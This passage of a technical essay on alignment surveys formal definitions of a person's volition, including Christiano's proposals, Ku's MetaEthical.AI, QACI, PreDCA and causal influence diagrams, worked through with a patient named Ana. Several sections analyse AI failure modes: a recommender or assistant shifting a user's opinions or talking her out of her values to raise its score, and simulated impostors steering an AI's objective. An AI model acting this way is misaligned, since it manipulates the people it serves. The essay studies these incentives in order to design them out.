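Christiano later proposed much smaller idealizations. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his plan for an agent called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected this to be easier to define than a goal and less sensitive to mistakes. But Hugh's understanding limits Arthur, so in chess Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when they are not. If Ana were the overseer, Arthur would book the operation, because she could not discover that the 5% was wrong just by thinking longer.

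In his comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano described the boxed model of a person as mostly superseded. He thought a more important part of the 2012 proposal was finding out what someone would want by seeing what they would actually do in favourable surroundings. He later gave two reasons for moving away from the original version: it wasn't clear that an AI able to acquire power could also reason about such an abstract definition, and the definition relied on hypothetical people who were very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions.

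*Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in 2021 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, outlines a replacement. Today's person hands the decision to the person they will be tomorrow, provided that the AI predicts they will be safe and well. Tomorrow's person does the same, and so on. The AI needs to keep people safe, gather resources that they can use for many purposes, and help once they have made up their minds, but it doesn't have to know what people at the end of the chain will want. An unaligned AI that sought power would have to plan for its own later copies in much the same way, so the chain shouldn't be too difficult for an equally capable AI to handle.

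This is the method of small steps again, with the same risk of drift. The report gives an example of drift that somebody causes deliberately. A brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years after seeing it you devote your life to making paperclips, without ever noticing any manipulation. Beforehand, you had no preference about which of many advertisements you saw, and if you had seen almost any of the others, you wouldn't have come to love paperclips. So the AI should give little weight to the version of you that loves paperclips, and follow what you would conclude on average across the futures that looked equally good to you in advance. Averaging over many possible interviewers would likewise protect Ana from a skilled one who wore her down.

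Averaging over your possible selves can mislead too. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, then most of your possible selves would go mad, and the one who breathes ordinary air would look like the exception. The report therefore favours conditions close to those people are adapted to, even when they are unusual among the possibilities.

Its authors aren't confident that all this can work. To average over possible futures, the AI must say what would have happened if a rival, or a later copy of itself, had chosen differently. They think this problem could remain unsolved even if the AI answered questions honestly. Selfishness also causes a new problem. Someone in one possible future may realize that their future resulted from an early mistake, but keep quiet because admitting this would make the AI choose a future in which they don't exist. Christiano didn't see a clear way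 to handle such cases.

The later version also gives the AI a smaller role. An ARC researcher wrote in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* that the group's work was no substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and what they value. On this view, the AI protects the process that forms a person's volition and leaves the person to carry it out. Other researchers went back to delegating to a hypothetical person, notably in the QACI proposal.

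### From neurons to decisions

In Christiano's definition, the person at the computer still thinks with the same brain, including its biases. June Ku's definition, MetaEthical.AI, is meant to separate someone's values from everything else in the brain and improve only the values. Ku introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) as a program that requires unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it.

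The model is a *causal Markov model*, which Ku describes in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* as a convenient way to generate a causal model in Pearl's sense. "Markov" means that the state at each moment depends only on the previous state and any outside inputs. Applying the same rule for getting from one state to the next at every moment gives a causal model with a variable for each part of the brain at each time.

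The program then looks for the *decision algorithm* that the brain carries out, described in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of neurons. It needs a map τ from brain states to decision states. If M is the rule that takes a brain state b to the next one, and D is the corresponding rule for decision states, the map has to satisfy

τ(M(b)) = D(τ(b))

This resembles Beckers and Halpern's test of whether a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one, with the decision algorithm as the coarse model. They compare two given models, whereas Ku searches all possible decision algorithms for the best one.

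Many will pass the test, so Ku adds four criteria for choosing among them:

- *Compression.* The algorithm should be a short summary of how the brain's states cause one another.
- *Coherence.* The person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and fit with her own ideas about what causes what.
- *Instrumental rationality.* She should choose good means to her ends. This includes her *higher-order* ends, which concern what to value and how to decide.
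- *Ambition.* The algorithm should explain as much of the brain as possible.

These criteria are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. They count strongly against the interpretation that Ana secretly wants complications and always picks the option she expects to like least, because it makes her as bad at choosing means as anyone could be. The interpretation that she wants exactly what she does is harder to reject. It makes her perfectly rational, so only compression, ambition and the fit with her brain's internal states could count against it. Looking inside the brain probably helps, since a real Ana has some state that changes when she hears a new complication rate, and an algorithm without beliefs would not explain that state.

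Criteria that favour rational interpretations can also hide real faults in a person's reasoning. Ana, for example, treated two independent 20% risks as a 20% risk overall. Her estimate would be coherent if she believed that the two stages always go wrong together, so Ku's program might attribute that belief to her and miss her mistake in arithmetic. Whether it does depends on how much weight it gives coherence relative to the other criteria.

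Once the program has found a decision algorithm, it has to work out what the person's beliefs and wants are about. Ku starts with sensations, each of which refers to its own occurrence, and builds everything else from them through logic and causation. A table might be whatever causes certain sights and bumps. A critic objected that we can't tell what someone wants from their brain alone. Two identical thermostats have opposite effects if one controls a heater and the other an air conditioner, so we have to look at what they are connected to. Ku replied that systems this simple refer only to their own states, while people can refer to the outside world because they reason about the causes of what they sense, in accordance with the axioms of Pearl's models. The definition therefore uses Pearl's theory to describe Ana's brain from the outside, and also requires her brain to reason in accordance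 with that theory for her to want anything beyond a sensation.

### Weighing a person's possible futures

Ku defines a person's *rational utility function* as the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value and how to decide, and avoided unrelated distortions of her values. Her own higher-order standards determine which decisions are better.

Ku first tried to extract those standards from the brain and apply them directly. Brains seemed too messy for that, so the final version simulates every possible continuation of the person. Each continuation ends up with a utility function, and the method combines these using a *social welfare function*, a rule for turning many individuals' preferences into one ranking. Each continuation is weighted by how well its decisions about values meet the person's higher-order standards, by its *agential identity*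 and by its likelihood. Agential identity resembles personal identity and measures how far the continuation's values are free of unrelated distortions. It is meant to ensure that we are learning about this person's dispositions and not a stranger's.

We can try this on Ana, whose W is 120 because she dreads hospitals. She would like to lose this dread, and without it her W would be 40. Suppose she can continue in only three ways, and that we multiply the three weights. The numbers are again invented.

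| Continuation | W | Meets her standards | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment cures her dread | 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
| Nothing changes | 120 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
| A head injury makes her reckless | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

At the true complication rate of 20%, a continuation of Ana chooses surgery if her W is below 50. If the continuations vote, surgery gets 44% of the weight and loses. Weighting by agential identity works as intended here, because the reckless Ana hardly counts. Weighting by likelihood is more questionable. It limits the influence of freak futures, but it also gives less weight to continuations in which Ana has improved in ways she would welcome but probably won't achieve. Without the likelihood weighting, surgery gets 74% and wins. The rule for combining the continuations matters as well. If we average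 their values of W instead of letting them vote, the average is about 84 with likelihood and 59 without it, so Ana declines surgery either way.

A reader found a gap in the original version, in which the utility functions only ranked outcomes. A ranking doesn't show whether someone would prefer a middling outcome or an even chance of the best and the worst. Ana faces this kind of choice, and she ranks a successful operation first, no operation second and a complication last whether her W is 40 or 120. Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to rank gambles as well as certain outcomes.

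### What counts as a distortion

Agential identity depends on being able to tell a distortion from a genuine change of mind. In a discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader asked how Ku could do this, since what is a bias in one person may be a matter of taste in another. The reader added that much of what makes people unique comes from their distortions, so removing them might leave everyone with the same values.

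Ku answered that a distortion is any change in a person's values that doesn't come from satisfying her own higher-order standards. Noise, biases and mere associations are likely examples, but they aren't part of the definition. Ku doesn't expect everyone to end up with the same values. Humans probably share many standards because they evolved together, but upbringing and surroundings create some differences, and even a shared standard can give different results for people with different starting points. Ku doesn't say what human standards are, but suspects that they require people to bring their values closer to *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which their principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together.

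For the interviews about stiff fingers, the answer implies that the change that came from learning that many patients play again counts in full if Ana's standards favour basing what she values on accurate information. Her loss of interest in music is a distortion unless one of her standards supports it. Tubert's rule separates the two changes in the same way, but Ku's definition can also remove Ana's dread of hospitals, which Tubert's would preserve.

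Another reader suggested that many people's moral views serve mainly to win status, and that such people may want to protect their views from further reflection. Ku replied that conscious views count for little unless they are supported by the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. The difficulty then lies in the standards. If someone's deepest standard really is never to reconsider, the definition has to follow it. And if the program wrongly identifies a habit as a standard, it will protect the habit and treat the person's attempts to break it as distortions.

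### The state of Ku's program

Ku wrote the MetaEthical.AI definition as code in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. Automated tests cover about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones, because a program meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Ku expected the rest to contain bugs, but fairly minor ones.

One reader predicted that some of the functions would describe things nobody knows how to compute, and cited the step that maps each brain to its rational self's values. Ku knew of only one uncomputable part, the measure of compression, which uses the length of the shortest program that could produce something. Replacing it with a finite approximation would answer the objection about computability, though Ku conceded that the computing time might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". The program also needs a causal model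 of the brain but includes no method for obtaining one.

Ku gave a talk in 2021 on the intuitions behind the project but had not posted a newer version of the theory on the forum by July 2026.

### How the two definitions differ

| | Christiano (2012) | Ku (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Puts the person at an unlimited computer | Lets the brain continue in every possible way |
| Permitted change | Anything that results | Changes that follow the person's own higher-order standards count most |
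| Output | A number that the person returns | A utility function combined from many continuations |

Ku criticizes Christiano's method for simulating the whole person, including their biases. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, go subtly mad in such strange surroundings, or gradually become someone else. Ku thinks it would be cleaner to understand how people reason about values and extrapolate from that alone. But the final version of Ku's program also simulates whole brains, which weakens this otherwise strong argument. The program's advantage over Christiano's method therefore depends entirely on the weights.

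Unlike those weights, Christiano's definition doesn't require the program to find Ana's standards among her neurons. It never labels any part of her brain as a belief or a value, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't affect it. One reader also preferred it because it makes weaker assumptions about the nature of ethics. Its weakness is that it can't reject any change in the simulated Ana. If she stopped caring about music after a century at the computer, her verdict would count just as much as if she had learned that patients play again.

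Ku expects a practical system to make its best guess about people's values from ordinary evidence rather than brain scans, but argues that it still needs an accurate concept of what it is trying to approximate. Two systems with the same evidence could therefore act differently if they used different concepts. If the evidence showed that a century of reflection would probably leave Ana indifferent to music, a system approximating Christiano's definition would give less weight to protecting her fingers, while one approximating Ku's would first try to find out what had made her indifferent.

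## Two definitions that start from a message or a policy

Christiano and Ku both start from brain data, so an AI using either definition has to recognize a person in those data. Two other proposals start from things that may be easier to identify. Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, starts from a file on a computer and relies on what someone would have written back if the file had been different. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA starts from people's policies, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. It uses counterfactuals to determine whose policy matters, then infers what that person wants from their policy.

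### A day with a different file

In QACI, an AI generates a large file of random data, which Leake calls the question, and sends it to the user's computer. The user spends a day with the file and sends back another file, the answer. The AI does nothing until it receives the answer, and afterwards its goal depends on what the user *would have* answered if the question had been different.

Suppose Ana is the user, and the file she actually spends the day with is gibberish. Her reply hardly matters, because the gibberish is only a placeholder for another message she could have received. We can ask what she would have written back if the file had given the true complication rate of 20% and asked whether she wanted the operation. This is do(I = 1) from her original model, with the exact message specified.

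One day is too short to answer hard questions, so Leake links questions in a chain. The first might ask for a utility function that represents human values. Each later question would contain the previous answer and a request to improve it, until an answer opened with an agreed phrase and gave a finished formula. The AI copies each answer into the next question without having to understand it. Leake also imagines fifty chains that start from different prompts, and a final chain that compares their results.

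Every link starts with the same Ana on the same morning, which limits how far her values can drift. When a person changes in small steps, each step starts where the last one ended. In a QACI chain, Ana's W might fall from 120 to 108 by the evening, but the next Ana would start at 120 again, with only the notes carried over. Persuasive notes could still cause drift, but they would have to persuade the original Ana each time. However, Ana can't learn anything that takes more than a day and won't fit in a file, such as what it is like to live with stiff fingers for a year.

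### Finding the file in a model of physics

"What if the file had been different?" is clear enough to a person, but a model of physics contains particles, not files. Leake worked out a precise version in 2023 with Julia Persson, a colleague at the research organization Orthogonal. Leake and Persson consider every universe that a computer could simulate, with more weight on those that have simpler starting points. In each one they look for a pair of programs:

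- f splits a complete state of the world, ω, into the file b and everything else, τ. So f(ω) = (b, τ).
- g puts the two back together and accepts any other file b′ of the same length. So g(b′, τ) is the same world with a different file in it.

The programs have to undo each other, which means that f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every b′.

Many pairs pass this test, including silly ones. A long enough program could "read" the file from the cracks in a rock. Each way of locating the file therefore gets a weight, which in simplified form is

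K(f, g) × P(ω) × average over b′ of [ S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (R_f + R_g) ]

K is higher for programs that are simpler to describe. P(ω) is the weight of the state containing the file under the laws of physics, and R_f and R_g are the programs' running times. S measures how much history the actual world shares with the altered one. A complicated τ carries no penalty, since the rest of the world is complicated wherever the file is.

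S requires that the altered world could have developed, under the laws of physics, from a past it shares with the actual world. A random file suits this requirement well because the generator could have produced a different file without anything else about Ana being different. Intervening on the file therefore gives the same answer as backtracking to a different random draw. The two methods gave different answers when only anxious patients looked up the complication rate, because the patient's own character affected whether they had the information.

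Otherwise the procedure follows Pearl's three steps. The designers give the AI two large records of the world, one from before the question existed and one from after it. The abduction step uses these records to narrow down which universe this is and where the file is in it. The action step replaces the file with g. The prediction step runs physics forward from the altered world until an answer appears.

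### Recognizing the answer and scoring actions

The definition has to find Ana's answer in a world that never existed, without mistaking some other data for it. So each answer carries a signature:

Sign(π, q′) = H(π, q′) followed by π

Here π is the text of the answer, q′ is the altered question, and H is a hash function that takes a lot of computing. Leake and Persson make the signature 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes, so unrelated data will practically never match it by chance. Because the signature depends on q′, an answer to one question can't pass as an answer to another. The weight of an answer is then

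QACI(q′)(π) = total weight of the places where Sign(π, q′) appears in the future of g(q′, τ)

The program f could exploit a loophole by computing the signature itself and "finding" an answer that nobody wrote. The penalty on running time should discourage this because H is slow, and Leake and Persson say they may eventually find a formal way to exclude it.

The first altered question is a short request, such as "return a good scoring of actions". The answer has to be a formula that gives every action a a score u(a) between 0 and 1. The formula receives the hypothesis about physics and the location of the question, so it can put further questions to Ana, and this is how a chain gets started. The AI's goal is the average over everything that might be true:

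Score(a) = weighted average of u(a) over universes, locations and answers

Leake and Persson may replace the average with a bargaining rule that gives the different scorers less reason to threaten one another. Scoring actions rather than whole futures is more practical because a weaker AI could take a modest action, such as printing some advice. Nobody can compute Score exactly, so the AI would have to guess at it, as with Christiano's U. In an earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake is hopeful because even a human can make some useful guesses about which actions would score well.

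### What a message avoids

Setting Ana's belief directly may be impossible if the neurons that encode it also shape how much she minds the complication. Replacing a file avoids that difficulty, because people build computers so that they can read and overwrite files. Ana reads the message and answers in her own words, so no one has to separate her values from her habits and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result isn't an obstacle.

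For the same reason, the message affects Ana only as reading it would. If she only half trusts it, her answer will reflect her distrust. Someone also has to choose the first message, although the answerers can decide what to find out after that.

The real file is random, so if Ana opens it and finds a sensible question, she can also infer that she is almost certainly in one of the hypothetical cases. Like Christiano's person at the unlimited computer, a partly selfish Ana might then serve her hypothetical self instead of the real one.

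Even "the same world with a different file" may not pick out one physical change, because, as *Why are counterfactuals elusive* points out, a change described in everyday terms usually leaves the physical details open. You can sometimes add a cloud to the sky when nobody is looking, but most changes are harder to make without side effects. Ana's file might exist on her disk, in her computer's memory and in a log of what the AI sent. If g changes only the copy on the disk, her computer may report that the file is corrupt, and she may spend the day dealing with technical support. The weights determine which version of the change counts, even if the designers intended a different one.

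### Who is really answering

The formulas identify a question and an answer but have no term for a person, so whatever turned the question into the answer counts as the user. If Ana falls ill at noon and a colleague finishes the job, the definition uses the colleague's answer. The designers therefore have to arrange for the right person, room and day beforehand. Leake suggests longer intervals, groups of people working together, and many separate intervals to choose from at random.

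The weights might also favour the wrong place, and *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* lists several ways this could happen. A pair of programs that works in the actual world might return garbage in most altered ones, and the garbage could outweigh the real answers. Arbitrary details of how one writes down a program could strongly affect the weights. At worst, intelligent beings elsewhere might deliberately make themselves easy to find.

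Suppose one of the simple universes contains a civilization that can simulate ours. It could run many copies of Ana's day and insert its own answers. The civilization would never contact the AI and might not exist. But the AI can't rule out that it is inside one of these simulations, and the formula counts every universe in which the right bits appear.

The weight the impostors need depends on how strongly the real answerers prefer one action over the other. Suppose the AI can either tell Ana the true rate or book her operation. The real answerers score these actions 0.9 and 0.2, and the impostors score them 0 and 1. If the impostors have a share h of the weight, telling her scores 0.9(1 − h) and booking scores 0.2(1 − h) + h, so booking wins once h is above about 41%. If the real answerers have only a mild preference, say 0.6 against 0.5, the threshold falls to about 9%. Without the limit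 of 1 on every score, impostors with a tiny share of the weight could decide the outcome by returning an enormous number.

The proposed defences rely mostly on time and causation. In an early note, *QACI*, Leake requires the question to come causally before the answer, and the answer before the AI, which excludes impostors who appear only later. Leake and Persson's rule for locating the file also keeps only the world-states with the highest weight, which is meant to select the copy closest in time and ignore any that an attacker makes afterwards. These rules should help against attackers in our own future, but they seem weaker against a simulation that contains the whole sequence in the right order. Leake and Persson considered having the answerers score whole futures, hoping the AI would give little weight to simulations in which it had little influence, but they weren't sure this would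 work.

### The people without whom the AI would not exist

Kosoy proposed PreDCA (*precursor detection, classification and assistance*) in 2022. It builds on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel. In PreDCA the AI itself has to find the user, whereas in QACI the designers choose the user and the formulas have to locate a file.

In this theory, an agent has beliefs about physics and about what various programs would output. If the physical world would differ depending on a program's output, the agent concludes that the universe is running that program. People count as programs. Ana's program takes in what she senses and returns what she does, so it determines her policy.

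Kosoy then defines a *precursor*. Let G be the AI, H some other agent, and Θ a hypothesis about the universe. H is a precursor of G if

there is some policy σ such that, if H followed σ in Θ, G's code would never run.

Suppose a programmer named Ines wrote the AI. If her policy had been to delete the code, the AI would not exist, so she is a precursor. Her parents and a colleague who could have burned down the office are precursors too, because anyone who could have prevented the AI qualifies, whether or not they helped create it. Kosoy notes that without a further condition, the AI might assist every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

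She therefore adds a test for the user, based on how closely two agents affect each other. We suppose the AI acts at random and measure how soon and how strongly its actions affect what another agent observes. If Ana sits in front of the AI's screen, she sees every character it prints, and its camera records most of what she does. Nobody else interacts as closely with the AI in its first minutes. The room has to be free of other agents, or the AI might pick the wrong one as its user. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares that mistake to the film *The Fly*.

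The precursor test also removes an incentive for the AI to change what Ana wants. The easiest way for an AI to serve whatever Ana wanted might be to persuade her to want less. But an agent whose existence depends on the AI's policy can't count as a precursor, which rules out the persuaded Ana and leaves only the Ana from before the AI. The test therefore excludes a manipulated Ana without having to define manipulation, but it also excludes an Ana who changed her mind because the AI told her the truth. Kosoy can reply that Ana's program already contains how she would respond to the truth, although a response isn't the same as a new set of values that the AI must serve.

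### When the hypothesis already settles what someone did

The precursor test can miss the person who wrote the AI. Suppose Ines wrote the AI, and its hypothesis includes an explicit statement that she finished the code. If we then suppose that she deleted the code, we contradict the hypothesis and no possibilities remain, so the test can't identify her as a precursor.

Kosoy calls such counterfactuals *hard*. They keep only the possibilities in which the supposition is true. This works when the agent has *Knightian uncertainty* about whether the supposition is true, which means that it assigns no definite probability to it. An agent can reasonably be uncertain in this way about its own future actions, but it may already be sure what Ines did. Pearl's interventions avoid this problem because they replace the equation for what Ines does.

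Kosoy's repair is a *soft* counterfactual. It takes all the less specific versions of the hypothesis, weights them by simplicity, applies the supposition to them and rescales what is left. For example, a less specific version might leave open whether Ines finishes the code but specify that the AI runs only if she does. If we suppose that she deletes the code, the AI never runs, so she is a precursor again.

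But another version might leave open what Ines does and add that a colleague would have finished the code anyway. That version also fits everything that happened, and in it the AI runs even if she deletes her work. So the result depends on which version is simpler, much as the answer for Armstrong's graph depended on the rules behind it. Kosoy also thought that hypotheses specific enough to cause the problem might be too complicated to get much weight, in which case the repair would rarely matter.

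### Reading wants from a program

Once the AI has found Ana's program, it has to work out what she wants. Kosoy's method looks for a utility function that is simple and that Ana's policy serves unusually well. We can score each candidate by

−log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well) − length of the utility function in bits

Suppose Ana faces 20 yes-or-no choices and makes every one of them correctly, given what she wants. There are about a million possible patterns of answers. With invented lengths, three candidates score as follows:

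| Candidate | Random policies that do as well | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She weighs harm against benefit | 1 in a million (20 bits) | 8 bits | 12 |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | 1 in a million (20 bits) | 20 bits | 0 |
| She wants the opposite of the first | all of them (0 bits) | 9 bits | −9 |

The method adds the normative assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This assumption rules out two of the candidates that Armstrong and Mindermann could not eliminate by simplicity alone.

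It also tolerates some mistakes. If one of Ana's 20 choices goes against her interests, 21 of the million patterns do at least as well as hers, and the first candidate's score falls from 12 to about 7.6, which still beats the other two. But if we can describe the mistake as an extra want using only 3 more bits, the longer utility function scores 20 − 11 = 9 and wins, so the AI would treat the mistake as something Ana values. The AI could treat her dread of hospitals as one of her values in the same way, if the dread is regular enough to describe briefly.

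Kosoy discusses another difficulty in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. If the AI infers a person's beliefs and utilities together, different combinations can produce the same decisions, so she suggests recovering only the product of the two. The same problem arose with Dora and Eli, though a full policy helps because it includes the choices the person would make when informed.

The other difficulty is that the AI can infer a utility function perfectly only from someone who already pursues it perfectly, and such a person wouldn't need the AI. With anyone else, errors in the inference might cancel out the benefit of the AI's better planning. Kosoy proposes giving the AI some advantage over the person, such as faster computing, and hopes to prove that this advantage outweighs the errors.

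### Soto's objections and Kosoy's replies

Martín Soto published a detailed critique of PreDCA, and Kosoy answered parts of it in the comments. One of his objections is to Kosoy's test for which programs the universe is running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another searches for a proof that the theory has none. If one succeeds, the other must fail. A universe that runs only the first program therefore also contains information about the second, so it may pass Kosoy's test for running both.

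This matters because the AI might detect people who aren't there. In Soto's example, a program simulates a person who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and reports only whether the person screamed. A program that just searches for the contradiction carries the same single bit of information, so the AI might detect a person in it too. Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person involves many other computations, such as everything else the person does while waiting. The search carries no information about those, so her test would not find a person in it. This seems a good answer for anything as complicated as a human being.

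A more serious objection is that the theory can't represent some ordinary wants. Under Kosoy's *monotonicity principle*, an agent must consider it at least as good for the universe to run more programs as to run fewer. So the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and for a selfish agent the worst outcome is death. But many people, like the man who would rather die than decline mentally, think some lives are worse than death. PreDCA would have to get his wants wrong. Kosoy long regarded this as the strongest objection to the theory and could offer only strange explanations. In a later note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

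Soto also worried about hostile simulations. Anyone running a simulation of the AI counts as a precursor, because they could have switched it off. Kosoy had originally planned for the AI to classify the precursors under each hypothesis and discard any hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Soto doubted that any classifier could be precise enough, because simulators could resemble humans as closely as they needed to. Kosoy replied that she no longer considered the classifier necessary, because the AI could instead discard any hypothesis in which the number of agents in a tight enough loop with it was not exactly one.

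Kosoy thought the simulators could not get into that loop and push the user out of it, because a convincing simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including Ana's responses to it. Soto suggested that the simulators might slow Ana down very slightly, in ways the AI couldn't detect. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would leave Ana within the threshold. She was more concerned that a simulation might contain only a rough sketch of Ana, good enough to fool the AI but not detailed enough to count as an agent. In that case the definition might have to accept rough sketches as possible users.

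Soto pointed out that the AI would search a vast space of hypotheses and that attacks could take countless forms. Kosoy answered that cryptographers also face countless possible attacks and still prove some protocols secure, under stated assumptions. Soto accepted that point. Kosoy, however, has not yet proved her own claim. She conjectures that two agents who reason as her theory prescribes, and who share a universe and most of their evidence, will reach similar beliefs. If so, the AI would take a simulation seriously only if Ana should too.

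Soto also feared that PreDCA would permanently lock in the quirks of present-day people. Kosoy didn't consider this a real problem, because if people now want future generations to make their own choices, their utility functions already include that. Her reply covers what people already want, but not what they would want only after learning more.

### Consulting a person and finding one

The two proposals use counterfactuals for different purposes. QACI uses them to work out what Ana would say if she had received a different message. PreDCA uses them to work out whether the AI would still exist if she had acted differently, which identifies her but doesn't show what she wants.

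PreDCA contains no intervention that informs Ana. It derives a utility function from her program as it is, and the AI pursues that function using its own evidence about the world. This can still give the right result for the operation. If the AI correctly infers that her W is 120 and has the true rate, it doesn't book the surgery. This holds her values fixed and replaces her belief, without the AI having to predict what Ana would do or feel if she knew the rate. PreDCA therefore avoids the questions about which leaflets she reads and in what order.

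QACI and PreDCA give different results when Ana would want to correct more than her beliefs. As a QACI answerer, she could write that the AI should disregard her dread of hospitals, which she thinks is silly, and the AI would then favour surgery. PreDCA would take her opinion of the dread into account only if that opinion were part of the utility function it found. Otherwise it would keep her from an operation she would be glad to have had. QACI can go wrong in the opposite direction, because an answerer who is showing off might tell the AI to ignore a fear that she should take into account.

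Leake regards PreDCA as an inspiration for QACI, but thought that PreDCA's mathematics might fail to single out the part of a user's mind whose wants the AI should serve. Leake also suggests that the two could be combined, with a chain of answerers finally returning a much-improved version of PreDCA as its formula. People would then have had a long time to look for errors in it before any AI relied on it.

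### Where the proposals stand

The published formalization of QACI, from 2023, leaves several parts as placeholders, including the exact definition of the hash function H and the rule for combining scores.

Kosoy has renamed PreDCA twice, first to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as informal and dependent on mathematics that doesn't exist yet. Kosoy's research aims at a general mathematical theory of agents, and she doesn't present PreDCA as the main reason for it. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she calls it "one candidate approach" to a provably safe AI. Her group was then just her and Appel. She requested money to hire a third researcher but raised nothing.

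Kosoy's publications since then have been about the underlying theory. As of May 2026, she had listed two new papers from 2025 and no newer post devoted to PreDCA. One paper studies learners that may give several predictions at once when they are unsure. According to Kosoy's summary, the other, with Appel as first author, proves limits on how much a decision-maker loses when its models give a set of probability distributions for each decision instead of a single one. Showing that an AI could learn which hypothesis about its user is true would require results of this kind, but they don't yet cover how to read a person's wants.

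## Making the defined volition an AI system's objective

Suppose we have defined Ana's volition and want an AI assistant to serve it. If we give the assistant a high score when Ana gets what she wants, it could also raise its score by changing what she wants. Kosoy's precursor test was partly meant to solve this problem. Designers can look for the problem before they build anything by using a *causal influence diagram* to trace which arrows lead from the assistant's actions to its score.

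### Reading incentives from a graph

Influence diagrams were originally used to help people make better decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal version to work out what an AI system has reason to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) narrows the question of control to things the system can influence.

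A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two special kinds of node. *Decision nodes* represent the system's choices, and *utility nodes* represent what its designers score it on. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses. The decision has no equation until the system adopts a policy. If we know the other equations, adding the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, and Pearl's interventions and counterfactuals apply to it.

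The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that chooses posts for a user. The posts shape the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine how often the user clicks. The recommender's score is the number of clicks. Its designers want it to find posts that suit the user's interests, but not to show polarizing posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues separate these two ways of getting clicks with a nested counterfactual. It is the number of clicks, U, that the posts actually shown would get if the user's opinions, O, were set to O_d, the opinions the user would have had after seeing some other posts, d. As an invented example, suppose the recommender shows ten political posts and gets six clicks, but the same posts would get only four if the user had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. The change in the user's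 opinions then accounts for two of the six clicks. The recommender has an *instrumental control incentive* over opinions if, under every policy that maximizes its score, replacing the opinions in this way changes the expected number of clicks.

Designers can often rule out such an incentive without knowing any of the equations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows one over a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. When such a path exists, some equations that fit the graph would create an incentive, but the real ones might not. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it ignores changes that the system causes without gaining from them.

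The recommender fails the test because a path leads from posts through opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring it on *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then does not raise the score. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on with their original opinions. If its training data come from people whose opinions had already shifted in response to earlier posts, the model includes the influence it was meant to remove. As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

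### Three ways to score Ana's assistant

Suppose Ana has just taken up the violin again, and her operation is three months away. As before, the complication would leave her with stiff fingers, its true rate is 20%, and she believes it is 5%. Her W is 40 today. Unless the assistant interferes, her W will rise to 120 by the day of the operation as playing comes to matter more to her.

The assistant can say nothing, or it can tell her the true rate. It can also tell her the rate and spend the three months talking her out of caring about music, which would bring her W down to 10. At the true rate, surgery is worth 10 − 20% × W to her, and declining is worth 0. The designers could take W from today, from the day of the operation, or from what it would have been on that day if the assistant had taken some *default action*. If the default is to say nothing, the scores are:

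| Assistant's action | What Ana does | Score by today's W (40) | Score by W after the action | Score by W under the default (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | surgery | 2 | −14 | −14 |
| Tells her the rate | declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells her and talks her out of music | surgery | 2 | 8 | −14 |

Scoring by the values Ana ends up with rewards the assistant for talking her out of music. Scoring by her values today gives it no reason to prefer that to saying nothing, but it rewards not telling her the rate. This is because Ana would want the operation by today's values, but when she has to decide, she would refuse it if she knew the rate. Telling her the rate is the best choice only under default-action scoring.

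If Ana's W would have stayed at 120 anyway, today's values and the default values would be the same, and both would reward telling her. The difference between today's values and the default values matters for an assistant that someone uses for years, because people's values change even without AI.

We can write default-action scoring as

Score(a) = E[ U(Y(a); W(a₀)) ]

where Y(a) is what happens if the assistant takes action a, and W(a₀) is the weight Ana would have had under the default a₀. This resembles the formula for the advisor reading, with values held fixed at their default level. It therefore also ignores any good reason the assistant might give her for minding the complication less.

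### Path-specific objectives

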